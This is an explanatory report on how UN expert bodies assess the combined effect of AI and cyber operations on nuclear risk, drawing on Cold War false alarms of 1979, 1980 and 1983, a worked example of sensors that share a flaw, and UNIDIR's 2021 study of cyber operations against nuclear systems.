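# How UN expert bodies assess the combined effect of AI and cyber operations on nuclear risk

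## Nuclear command systems, AI, cyber operations and the UN bodies that study them

Several United Nations (UN) expert bodies have examined whether artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber operations together could make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, alter, disrupt or damage another party's systems. UN texts usually use the term "information and communications technology" (ICT), and "ICT security" roughly means cyber security. The bodies include the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which advises the Secretary-General; the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR); groups in which governments negotiate on cyber security; and panels convened by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Much of their concern is about human decisions. For example, a leader might order a launch because computers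 show an attack that is not happening, or because an intrusion into a warning system looks like the start of a real attack.

Nine states hold nuclear weapons. In *World nuclear forces*, the yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, including 4,012 on missiles or at bases with operational forces. SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) lists 5,420 warheads for Russia, 5,042 for the United States, 620 for China, 370 for France, 225 for the United Kingdom, 190 for India, 170 for Pakistan, 90 for Israel and 60 for North Korea. The total fell by 54 in a year only because there were fewer retired warheads; the usable stockpiles grew by about 130. Roughly 2,100 to 2,200 warheads, mostly American and Russian,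 are on high alert, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026). New START, the last treaty that capped the strategic arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026.

### From detection to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. The American system has the fullest public record. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the "always/never" rule that governs them, under which a presidential launch order must always get through and no weapon may ever launch or detonate without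 one. These requirements conflict because anything that speeds up an order also leaves less time to catch a mistaken one.

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, set out the sequence minute by minute. In his scenario, Russia attacks with long-range missiles and the president responds before they land.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Stage | Events |
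|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensing | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Assessment | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–10 | Assessment | At medium or high confidence, officers alert the president; the head of US Strategic Command explains the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Sensing | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets |
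| 10–17 | Decision | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | Order | The president proves his identity with a code; the Pentagon's command centre sends the order |
| 20–27 | Execution | Crews check the order and unlock their missiles; land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Impact | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

Sensing relies on a safeguard called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service explains that the warning system compares two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, so that a fault in one should not show up in the other. Blair's timeline shows a weakness in this safeguard, because the radars report only after ten minutes or more, when the president has already heard the first briefing. Until then, the warning rests on satellites and any other available intelligence.

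Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI software that merges the output of many sensors to tell warheads from decoys, reduce false positives and confirm threats sooner. Attackers could also interfere with this process. *The Cyber–Nuclear Nexus* (Wan, Kastelic and Krabill, 2021) lists spoofing, the injection of false targets into radar systems, among the known forms of interference. If the merging software learns from data, an attacker could also corrupt that data so that the software later gives wrong outputs, which is called data poisoning. Two sensors protect against error only if they fail independently, and a flaw in a single program that interprets both could make both readings wrong at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a component, data source or defect.

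Time is the constraint at the decision stage. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reports expert estimates that a president would have less than ten minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces gives the same figure for absorbing the information, reviewing options and choosing. Blair's scenario allows about seven minutes after the briefing. Senior advisers may not reach the conference line in time, which Blair notes has happened in exercises and real events. Such pressure makes it attractive to use a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information or suggests options for a human who makes the decision. It also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A cyber operation could disrupt this stage without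 touching a weapon, by cutting the conference line or altering the information on the screen.

The short deadline is partly a matter of policy. The president is allowed to wait for the missiles to land, and Knight-Boyle attributes the time pressure to the silo-based missiles, which an incoming strike could destroy on the ground. Submarines do not have this deadline. In Blair's scenario, they begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already hit.

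Once the president has chosen, the command centre turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Saltini and her co-authors suggest AI could route such messages through a damaged or contested network faster than people could. Cortino and Murphy note that an adversary could also use AI to disrupt orders or sensor data and slow the response. Errors can also happen without an attack. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

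The crews then compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five two-person crews, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

These times do not apply to other countries. Saltini and her co-authors describe Chinese NC3 as simpler and free of Cold War hardware. They describe Indian and Pakistani command as concentrated in fewer hubs near the political centre, which raises worries about single points of failure. Neighbouring countries also have less warning, because missiles between them travel a shorter distance.

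Knight-Boyle notes that the old American equipment was largely immune to cyber operations because it had no connection to the internet, and expects vulnerability to grow as upgrades bring in modern networks. But some experts cited by Wan and his co-authors argue that an attacker can compromise even isolated systems. The US Congress requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would hold up under cyberattack.

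### Three places where AI can enter

Public debate tends to conflate three uses of AI that carry different risks: AI that launches weapons, AI inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) that informs the humans in charge, and AI in the wider intelligence and conventional military systems that shape what leaders believe.

The nearest historical case of a machine that launches nuclear weapons is the Soviet system Perimeter. It could send command rockets to relay launch orders to missile silos, and Wan and colleagues report that it also appears to have a fully automated mode, "Dead Hand", which by all indications nobody ever activated. Perimeter shows that a nuclear-armed state considered automatic retaliation worth building, but it predates modern machine learning and so is weak evidence of how present-day AI would perform in the role. Autonomy in a delivery vehicle is a related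 case, though it differs from a machine deciding to attack. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly steer itself once deployed.

AI inside NC3 is closer to current practice, though the evidence is thin. Computers have done part of the work since the 1950s, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as integral to nuclear operations for decades. The open question is therefore which newer methods will be adopted, and for which tasks. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI was "central" to modernising NC3 and that humans would still make the final decisions. Saltini and colleagues conclude that the integration of advanced AI is very probably under way, and cite work with OpenAI and Anthropic models at US nuclear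 weapons laboratories. That work shows that researchers are testing models on nuclear questions, but not that a warning centre relies on one. The News describes a more limited role, in which AI is thought to do support work such as maintenance and monitoring and to have no part in launch or targeting decisions.

The wider intelligence picture is the hardest of the three to isolate. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI argue in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that AI can raise nuclear risk even when it is not used in nuclear systems. It may shorten decision time in a conventional war, or push a commander towards action with a recommendation that nobody can explain. A pledge of human control, such as the one central to the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, does not solve this problem, because a president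 with sole power to order a launch can still base the decision on an assessment that software produced several steps earlier.

Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. Most US NC3 systems serve both kinds of mission. Early-warning satellites, for instance, also watch for non-nuclear missile attacks. Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of a state using AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system with both roles. The attacker may want only an advantage in a conventional conflict, but the victim could interpret the attack as an attempt to blind its nuclear forces and respond accordingly. In this case AI and cyber operations act together, and the escalation could happen even with humans fully in control on both sides.

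### Stability and the kinds of unintended use

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first, even in a crisis. It depends on what each side believes about its own ability to retaliate. A cyber operation that casts doubt on that ability can weaken stability even if it damages nothing, because a government that fears losing its weapons, or its means of commanding them, has a reason to use them early.

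Nuclear use that nobody planned can come about in several ways:

- **Accidental use** follows from a malfunction or a mistake, such as a fault that sets off a weapon.
- **Unauthorised use** is a launch by someone without the right to order it, for example a rogue officer or an intruder who forges a command.
- **Inadvertent use** is the end of an inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe through steps whose author did not expect or intend that effect.

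Writers draw the boundaries between these labels differently, and SIPRI's paper counts unauthorised acts as accidental. A launch on a false warning fits none of the labels neatly, because the leader has full authority and intends to fire but is wrong about the facts. This is what most people have in mind when they speak of nuclear war by mistake, and it is where existing safeguards help least. Knight-Boyle judges that codes, weapon locks and keys that several people must turn together make a launch without a presidential order extremely unlikely. These safeguards cannot detect that a genuine order rests on a false belief. AI and cyber operations matter most in the parts of the system that people use to work out what is happening.

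The UN discussions of AI and cyber operations are mostly about nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. The term "nuclear security" is misleading here because in much official usage it means protecting nuclear material and plants from theft and sabotage. Stuxnet, the malware that came to light in 2010 and damaged equipment at Iranian nuclear facilities, fits that definition. It proved that code could wreck physical machinery, but it did not involve a warhead or launch order.

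### Who speaks at the UN, and with what authority

The UN's expert texts differ greatly in political weight, though none is legally binding. Those negotiated by governments carry the most weight. An open-ended working group is so called because every member state can join, and one worked on ICT security from 2021 to 2025. When such a group agrees on a text by consensus, every participating government has accepted the wording, which makes the text a political commitment and often a cautious one.

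A group of governmental experts is usually smaller. Selected governments nominated the 15 to 25 members of each of the UN's cyber groups of this type, and these groups too worked by consensus. However, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons is open to all parties to the convention under which it meets.

The Advisory Board consists of individuals and does not negotiate for governments, so it can be blunter than a body of states. For example, its members said they were alarmed at the idea of AI in NC3. But the Board's recommendations do not bind governments. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025), it had 15 members that year, plus the director of UNIDIR, whose post gives him a seat. The members included Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START; Anton Khlopkov, who directs a research centre in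 Moscow; and Dong Zhihua, a former Chinese consul-general. The chair, Shorna-Kay Richards, was Jamaica's ambassador to Japan.

UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the UN, funded mostly by voluntary contributions. In 2024 it raised $13.9 million from 46 donors, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons. Its publications carry a notice that the views in them do not necessarily reflect those of the UN or the institute. Wan and his co-authors state that they worked from public information, which is a serious limit because governments keep the details of their command systems secret. The Advisory Board is also UNIDIR's board of trustees, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent bodies would be.

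Panels convened by UNODA have the least formal standing. Youth4Disarmament's *Youth Leaders Map the Nuclear–AI–Cyber Nexus and Call for Action* (2025) describes a July 2025 webinar with speakers from UNODA, UNIDIR and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Beyza Ünal, the head of UNODA's science and technology unit, said there that AI, quantum computing and cyber technologies increasingly share infrastructure with NC3. Her position gives the remark some weight as expert opinion, but no government negotiated it and no UN body adopted it.

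## Cold War false alarms and what AI and cyber interference would change

Missile warning systems have produced false alarms since their earliest years. In October 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Jimmy Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960. Each time, the commander of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that assesses warnings, had reported no confidence that an attack was under way.

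American officers dealt with doubtful signals through three levels of emergency conference, described in Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators. Duty officers held a missile display conference, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would bring in the president. In 1979 there were 78 display conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and another 1,544 about routine matters. Officers held four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 and, as of the report, had never held a missile attack conference. The records of two of those four cases, and of a Soviet false alarm in 1983, are detailed enough to show what exposed each mistake.

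### The test attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command post in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. The main official account is an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Odom, a White House military aide, passed it up the chain with a cover note, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A test scenario had entered the live warning display, and the system had automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

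Software that simulated an attack was running on NORAD's computers as a test, and it crossed into the live display in a way that NORAD's commander later said nobody could reproduce. Newspapers blamed a training tape loaded by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

Submarine missiles leave the least warning time. One American radar system of the period gave three to seven minutes' warning of launches off the coast. In this case officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong, because some sensor data reached them directly. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected no submarine missiles. The deputy director for operations at the Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference,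 which judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, by Brown's account. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD assessed that there was no attack. Either figure is close to the whole warning time for a strike from nearby submarines. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. No nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert.

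Brown concluded that the system had worked as designed. The State Department's *National Security Policy*, an official collection of documents, records that Carter wrote on Brown's memo that the incident was "a serious mistake" and that he should have heard of it immediately. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that nobody could tell from Brown's explanation what had happened. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Brzezinski took a call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 missiles and was one minute from telephoning the president. That story is second-hand, and Brown's memo does not mention it.

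A call the month before is better documented. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke Odom, who told Brzezinski that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

Brown also assured Carter that a new rule against connecting the test computer without notice had eliminated the chance of a repeat. Four months later, it happened again on two consecutive days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar computer treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and on 6 March an operator in Australia followed a wrong instruction and set a switch so that test data went out as real. The staff recognised both errors immediately. On the second day,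 they had 72 hours' notice of the test and an open telephone line to everyone involved. The Air Force later moved testing to a separate facility, which cost $16 million.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number rose. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the new number as 200. In less than two minutes the command had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD said by telephone that it saw no missiles. Six minutes after the first alarm, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and then 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

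The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in the device that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent these messages to test the lines, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it stayed clear, and the staff there could not see what they were sending out.

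Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different data. The duty officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference mainly to close the incident, and NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first alarm, about as long as a land-based Soviet missile would have taken to arrive.

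Engineers then installed a program to catch any repeat of the error. On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, the error came back. The program did not identify it in time, and bomber crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes. Contractors concluded that the chip had caused the error, although Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests.

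Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had "in no way" been close to nuclear war. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, stated in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are compatible because starting bomber engines is far from launching a weapon, but the other side may be able to see it. When reporters asked at the time whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a Pentagon official could not rule it out. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that the same faults could have led to much greater escalation if they had coincided with a political crisis or Soviet missile tests.

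### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a command centre south of Moscow reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States. Reports of more launches followed, five in all. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the most likely physical explanation. The satellite, the sun and an American missile field in Montana had lined up, and high clouds above the field probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult light.

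The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found nothing wrong. However, the operators could also see the satellite's picture, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov also reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the United States would not start a war with so few missiles, and that the system was new and had given false alarms before. He reported to the next command centre that the alarm was false.

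This check was weaker than the American ones because the picture and the alarm came from the same satellite. They differed only in whether a person or an algorithm interpreted the data.

Forden and his co-authors estimated that Soviet radars gave leaders up to 15 minutes, which the satellites were meant to extend to about 30. Podvig, one of the co-authors, has since revised this. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), he argues that the satellites could not lengthen the time for a decision because the Soviet Union had no radars outside its territory to confirm their reports early. He also considers the danger of the incident "somewhat exaggerated". Petrov could not order a launch, and although the alarm probably reached the General Staff automatically, as other alarms had, there is no evidence that anyone there prepared to act on it. Even if the leaders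 had believed the alarm, the procedure was to issue a preliminary command that made a launch order possible, and then normally to wait until nuclear explosions on Soviet territory confirmed the attack.

Podvig's argument about the procedure is persuasive, but it rests largely on memoirs and interviews because almost no Soviet documents on such accidents are available. It also may not apply to Russia today. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed the use of nuclear weapons if there is reliable data that a ballistic missile attack is under way, although Podvig thinks the basic procedure is probably unchanged.

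### How AI and cyber interference could defeat the checks

In all three cases, people checked a computer's warning against information the computer had not processed. The American officers used direct sensor data, and Petrov used an image. AI and cyber interference could each make this check impossible.

AI could leave no time to check an alarm. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, warns that fast analysis can speed up a conflict and press leaders to decide before they have considered the alternatives. She contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it gave both sides time. Precautions can outrun checking even without AI. In the 1980 alarm, the bomber crews had their orders in less than two minutes, but the formal all-clear took half an hour.

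Automation bias would affect people who still had time to check. Soviet operators knew that their warning system was unreliable, and Podvig lists this distrust among the reasons false alarms went no further. In the mid-1970s a malfunction ordered about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces onto combat alert, and only one obeyed. Operators would trust a better system more, so they would be less likely to question its rare errors. In the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), the head of the Arms Control Association, expects the bias to affect decision-makers under stress. SIPRI adds that operators may lose the skills needed to notice an error. Both are expert judgements, and neither comes from a trial with warning crews.

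Opaque output would hide the clues that helped people recognise these false alarms. The errors of 1980 were easy to spot because the numbers were absurd and differed from screen to screen. Petrov could count the missiles. If software had reduced the same data to a single high-confidence statement that an attack was under way, people would have had much less to question. Kimball cites a warning from Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, that combining many sources into one picture can create "false confidence" in it.

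Corrupted data could make a false alarm more convincing than any of the historical ones, because an intruder can try to produce plausible data rather than the nonsense a broken chip produces. UNIDIR's study of cyber operations against nuclear weapons systems covers how exposed these systems are. Interference could also make a real warning look false. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews of 1980 could have handled a genuine attack if stray and erroneous data had come first, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a real one.

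Public statements leave it unclear how much of this applies to warning systems now in use. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data (quoted in Kimball).

### Why the combination is worse than the sum

Software trained to interpret both satellite and radar data may misread an unusual situation even without interference, as the Soviet algorithm did, but the two kinds of data will often be unusual at different times. Without shared software, an intruder has to falsify two streams of data and make them agree. If the two systems share a model or channel, the intruder has to corrupt only that, and the two readings will then agree, which officers take as confirmation.

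The faulty chip in 1980 caused a mild common-cause failure, in which one component sent false warnings to several command posts. Luck limited the harm. The errors were random, so the screens disagreed, and NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route. A flawed AI model that supplied every screen would produce the same error on all of them.

In a hypothetical example, two sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and always detect a real attack. The chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million.

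If the sensors fail independently, both give a false alarm on the same day with a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one day in a million. If they share a flaw that makes the second fail in one of every ten cases where the first does, the probability is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one day in 10,000. The chance that a double alarm means a real attack is then approximately

chance of attack ÷ (chance of attack + chance of a false double alarm).

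| | Independent sensors | Sensors with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the second sensor gives a false alarm when the first does | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Days with a false double alarm | 1 in a million (about once in 2,700 years) | 1 in 10,000 (about once in 27 years) |
| Chance that a double alarm means a real attack | About 50% | About 1% |

With only one alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 0.1%. A second alarm from an independent sensor raises it to 50%, but one from a sensor with the shared flaw raises it only to 1%. The officer on duty sees the same two alarms in both cases. If he wrongly believes the sensors are independent, he will think an attack is about fifty times as likely as it is.

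If an intruder could trigger both sensors whenever he triggered one, the second would add no information, and the chance that a double alarm was real would fall back to 0.1%. He could also time the false alarm for a severe crisis, when the daily chance of a real attack might be one in 1,000. About one in 1,000 double alarms from independent sensors would then be false, compared with about one in eleven from sensors with the shared flaw. Leaders would have good reason to believe the alarm in both cases, so a hidden flaw is most dangerous when tension is already high.

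### The case that AI would make false alarms rarer

The same history supports a more favourable view of automation. People caused several of the errors. In March 1980 an instruction to throw a switch the wrong way caused test data to go out as real. People also took 32 minutes to close an incident that a simple comparison could have settled in seconds, since the messages showed thousands of missiles while the sensors detected none.

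Much of the repair work after 1980 consisted of automatic checks. GAO had identified insufficient software checks on outgoing messages as one cause of the failures. NORAD added programs that traced each message to confirm that its output matched its input, and monitors that alerted staff whenever a live warning left the building. After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle, and later hardware and software changes filtered out rare reflections. By 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of data on natural events that can look like launches.

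Machine learning could plausibly distinguish real launches from lookalikes better than older software. Warning satellites have to be sensitive enough to miss nothing, so they also detect other sources of heat. Hart and Goldwater described the balance between missed launches and irrelevant detections as a continuing problem. A program trained on decades of such detections might recognise sunlight on clouds at once. It could also monitor the whole network for signs of tampering, or detect that a message did not match its supposed source.

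AI could also give leaders more time to decide, as Sethi accepts, because faster collection and analysis can give them a fuller picture earlier. If AI cut a five-minute assessment to one minute, a president with less than ten minutes to decide would gain four. Human judgement is also fallible. Petrov was right, but his belief that an attack would involve many missiles could have misled him if someone had launched only a few.

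Suppose the worked example included an additional AI check that was unaffected by the shared flaw, rejected nine out of ten false double alarms and never rejected a real one. False double alarms would fall from one day in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the chance that a remaining double alarm meant an attack would rise from 1% to about 9%. This benefit depends on the strong assumptions that the check shares no data or weaknesses with the sensors it is checking and that it never dismisses a real attack. The second assumption is hard to establish because no country has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train and test the program on simulations. An added check can also fail at its main task, as the program that engineers installed after 3 June 1980 did three days later, on the fault it was meant to catch.

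### What would decide between the two

The disagreement is largely about facts that governments could measure, although the results would mostly be secret.

The most useful number is how often the second sensor chain fails when the first does, which is where the table's two columns differ. Testers could expose complete warning systems to unusual natural conditions, broken components and simulated tampering, and count how often both chains fail with and without shared AI software. If joint failures stayed about as rare as they would be if the chains failed independently, most of the argument about common causes would be much weaker. If joint failures became much more frequent, a lower rate of false alarms from each sensor would do little to make up for it.

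Trials could test automation bias by having some trained crews work with AI advice that is sometimes wrong and others work without it, all under realistic time limits. The trials would compare how many false alarms each group accepted and how many real attacks it rejected. An average over easy cases would not be enough, because the danger lies in the rare cases where the software gives wrong advice with high confidence. Experiments that put language models in charge of simulated crises test how a model chooses a response, not how well people catch its errors.

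Whether AI gives the president more time to decide depends on policy as much as on the speed of the analysis. The president could use the minutes saved to deliberate, or commanders could shorten the schedule and expect an earlier decision. Exercises would show which of these happens.

After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings, under most conditions, with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. An AI system that supplements this direct data is much safer than one that replaces it. Sethi proposes physically separating launch command from early warning and decision support. This would stop a software error from directly causing a launch, but it would not stop a genuine launch order based on a false warning.

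## UNIDIR's study of cyber operations against nuclear weapons systems

The Cold War's false alarms came from faulty parts, human mistakes and unusual light. UNIDIR studied deliberate interference in its 2021 paper *The Cyber–Nuclear Nexus*, by Wilfred Wan, Andraz Kastelic and Eleanor Krabill, and at a workshop on 30 November and 1 December that year. Earlier studies had listed the parts of a nuclear arsenal that an intruder might reach. Wan and colleagues asked which of these intrusions could lead a nuclear-armed state to consider using nuclear weapons.

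The UNIDIR study draws mainly on governments' published nuclear and cyber strategies, and on academic articles where official documents were missing. Published doctrine is partly a signal to adversaries, so the study advises against taking it at face value. Governments also use different terms, and one may write of "information warfare" where another writes of "cyber operations". The method can identify which intrusions governments keep open the option of answering with nuclear weapons, but it cannot predict what a leader would do.

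The paper's main premise is that nuclear weapons serve chiefly to deter, and that deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after an attack. A state's red lines should therefore begin with intrusions that threaten this ability. The table summarises the positions as of 2021.

| State | Stated conditions for nuclear use | Room for a nuclear response to a cyber operation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Extreme circumstances", including major non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command or warning systems | Explicit: doctrine lists cyber among the non-nuclear strategic threats |
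| Russia | A threat to the state's existence, or an attack on sites that its nuclear response depends on | Implied: doctrine leaves the kind of attack open |
| France, United Kingdom | Extreme circumstances of self-defence | Implied: both mention new routes to escalation |
| China | No first use | None on paper |
| India | No first use, except after a major biological or chemical attack | None on paper, but officials have called the doctrine "evolving" |
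| Pakistan | No published doctrine; aims to deter "all forms of aggression" | Wide |
| North Korea | To repel an invasion or attack by a hostile nuclear state | Wide, because little is public |
| Israel | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | Wide, because almost nothing is public |

Much of this vagueness is deliberate, because a government that states an exact threshold tells its adversaries how far they can go. But Wan argued in a commentary for the European Leadership Network that unclear red lines are why an intrusion could escalate further than the intruder intended.

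### Direct and indirect interactions

Wan and colleagues distinguish direct interactions, in which a cyber operation reaches nuclear forces or their support systems, from indirect ones, in which it makes nuclear use more likely without reaching them.

Missile submarines are a target for direct interactions because several states count on them to survive a first strike. Submarines at sea have little contact with outside networks, but an intruder could get in earlier, through a supplier or during maintenance. In May 2021 someone used malware against a Russian company linked to submarine design, apparently without success. In the 1990s, American testers got into the system that broadcasts launch orders to Trident submarines.

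Land-based mobile missiles survive by being hard to find, and cyber operations combined with other technologies have made them easier to track. A country that also has submarines and bombers could tolerate this better than one with a small and less varied arsenal, which might see the tracking as a threat to its whole deterrent. Cyber operations also target command and warning systems, and intruders have got into a classified satellite communications channel in India.

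Indirect interactions often occur through conventional war. In 2007 Israel allegedly used a cyber operation to blind Syrian air defences while its aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor. A nuclear-armed state that expected such an attack might worry that its nuclear weapons were vulnerable to conventional bombs. Others occur through what people believe. In 2016, Pakistan's defence minister made a nuclear threat against Israel on Twitter after reading a fake news story, and the Israeli defence ministry calmed the situation by pointing out that the story's quotation was invented. Cutting communications could also be dangerous. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers on a Soviet submarine that had reportedly lost contact with Moscow had to decide for themselves whether to launch.

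The paper does not apply the distinction consistently. It discusses attacks on critical infrastructure, such as energy or healthcare, under direct interactions because some states promise in their doctrines to protect their population or "vital interests", even though such attacks need not involve nuclear forces. The distinction matters for prevention because better security around nuclear systems does not stop a blackout or a false news story.

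### An intruder in a shared system

UNIDIR organised the online workshop with the University of Leicester and Yale–NUS College in Singapore, bringing together diplomats and experts on nuclear and cyber policy. The workshop's *Summary Report*, by Kawamoto, Krabill and Spencer (2022), does not attribute remarks to individuals, so readers cannot judge the expertise behind a remark and often cannot tell how many people agreed with it. The participants were very concerned about misperception. They discussed the "cybersecurity dilemma", in which a government finds an intruder in its network and cannot readily tell whether the intruder is there to spy or to sabotage. The two purposes also overlap, because spies can collect information that saboteurs later need.

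The following hypothetical case combines points from the paper and the workshop. Two nuclear-armed states are in a border dispute, and both have put conventional forces on alert. Engineers in one state, the defender, find unfamiliar code in the ground network that controls its communications satellites. These satellites carry orders to both ordinary army units and the nuclear forces.

When engineers find malware during a crisis, they try to establish how long it has been there. Malware can lie dormant for months or even years (Ünal, 2018, *Cyber Armageddon*), so the intrusion may be much older than the dispute. But the defender's ministers learn about it during the crisis, and workshop participants thought that spying which causes no alarm in peacetime could look like preparation for battle when tension is high.

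Next, the engineers try to work out what the code is for. So far it has only copied messages, but the same access might allow someone to block or alter them. Because the evidence fits both spying and preparation for sabotage, the ministers mostly rely on what they already believed about their rival.

The ministers also want to know who is responsible. Analysts can often trace an operation from clues in the code, but not always with certainty. Wan and colleagues expect that circumstantial evidence could be enough to prompt a forceful response when the target is this sensitive. With the rival's troops at the border, suspicion would fall on the rival even if a third country had planted the code.

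Finally, nobody can prove that the defender's other networks are clean. In Ünal and Lewis (2018), *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, the authors argue that leaders cannot trust a compromised system when they make decisions. The defender's leaders now doubt that a launch order would get through, although nothing has broken. They have several options, and each carries a risk:

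| Response | If the intruder is only spying | If the intruder is preparing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Watch quietly | The defender learns about the intruder without escalation | The intruder can still strike |
| Remove the code | The spying stops, at least for a time | The attack may fail, unless the engineers missed something |
| Ask the rival over a hotline | The crisis may cool, though the rival may deny everything | The rival learns of the discovery and may strike sooner |
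| Disperse nuclear forces | The rival sees what looks like preparation for war | More of the forces survive |
| Retaliate | The defender starts a conflict over espionage | The defender may limit the damage, or widen the war |

If the defender sends its mobile missiles out of their bases, the rival's leaders may not connect the move with the code, which their intelligence service may have planted years ago as routine spying. They would see a nuclear-armed opponent getting ready to fight, so they would disperse their own forces. The defender would take this as proof that an attack was coming.

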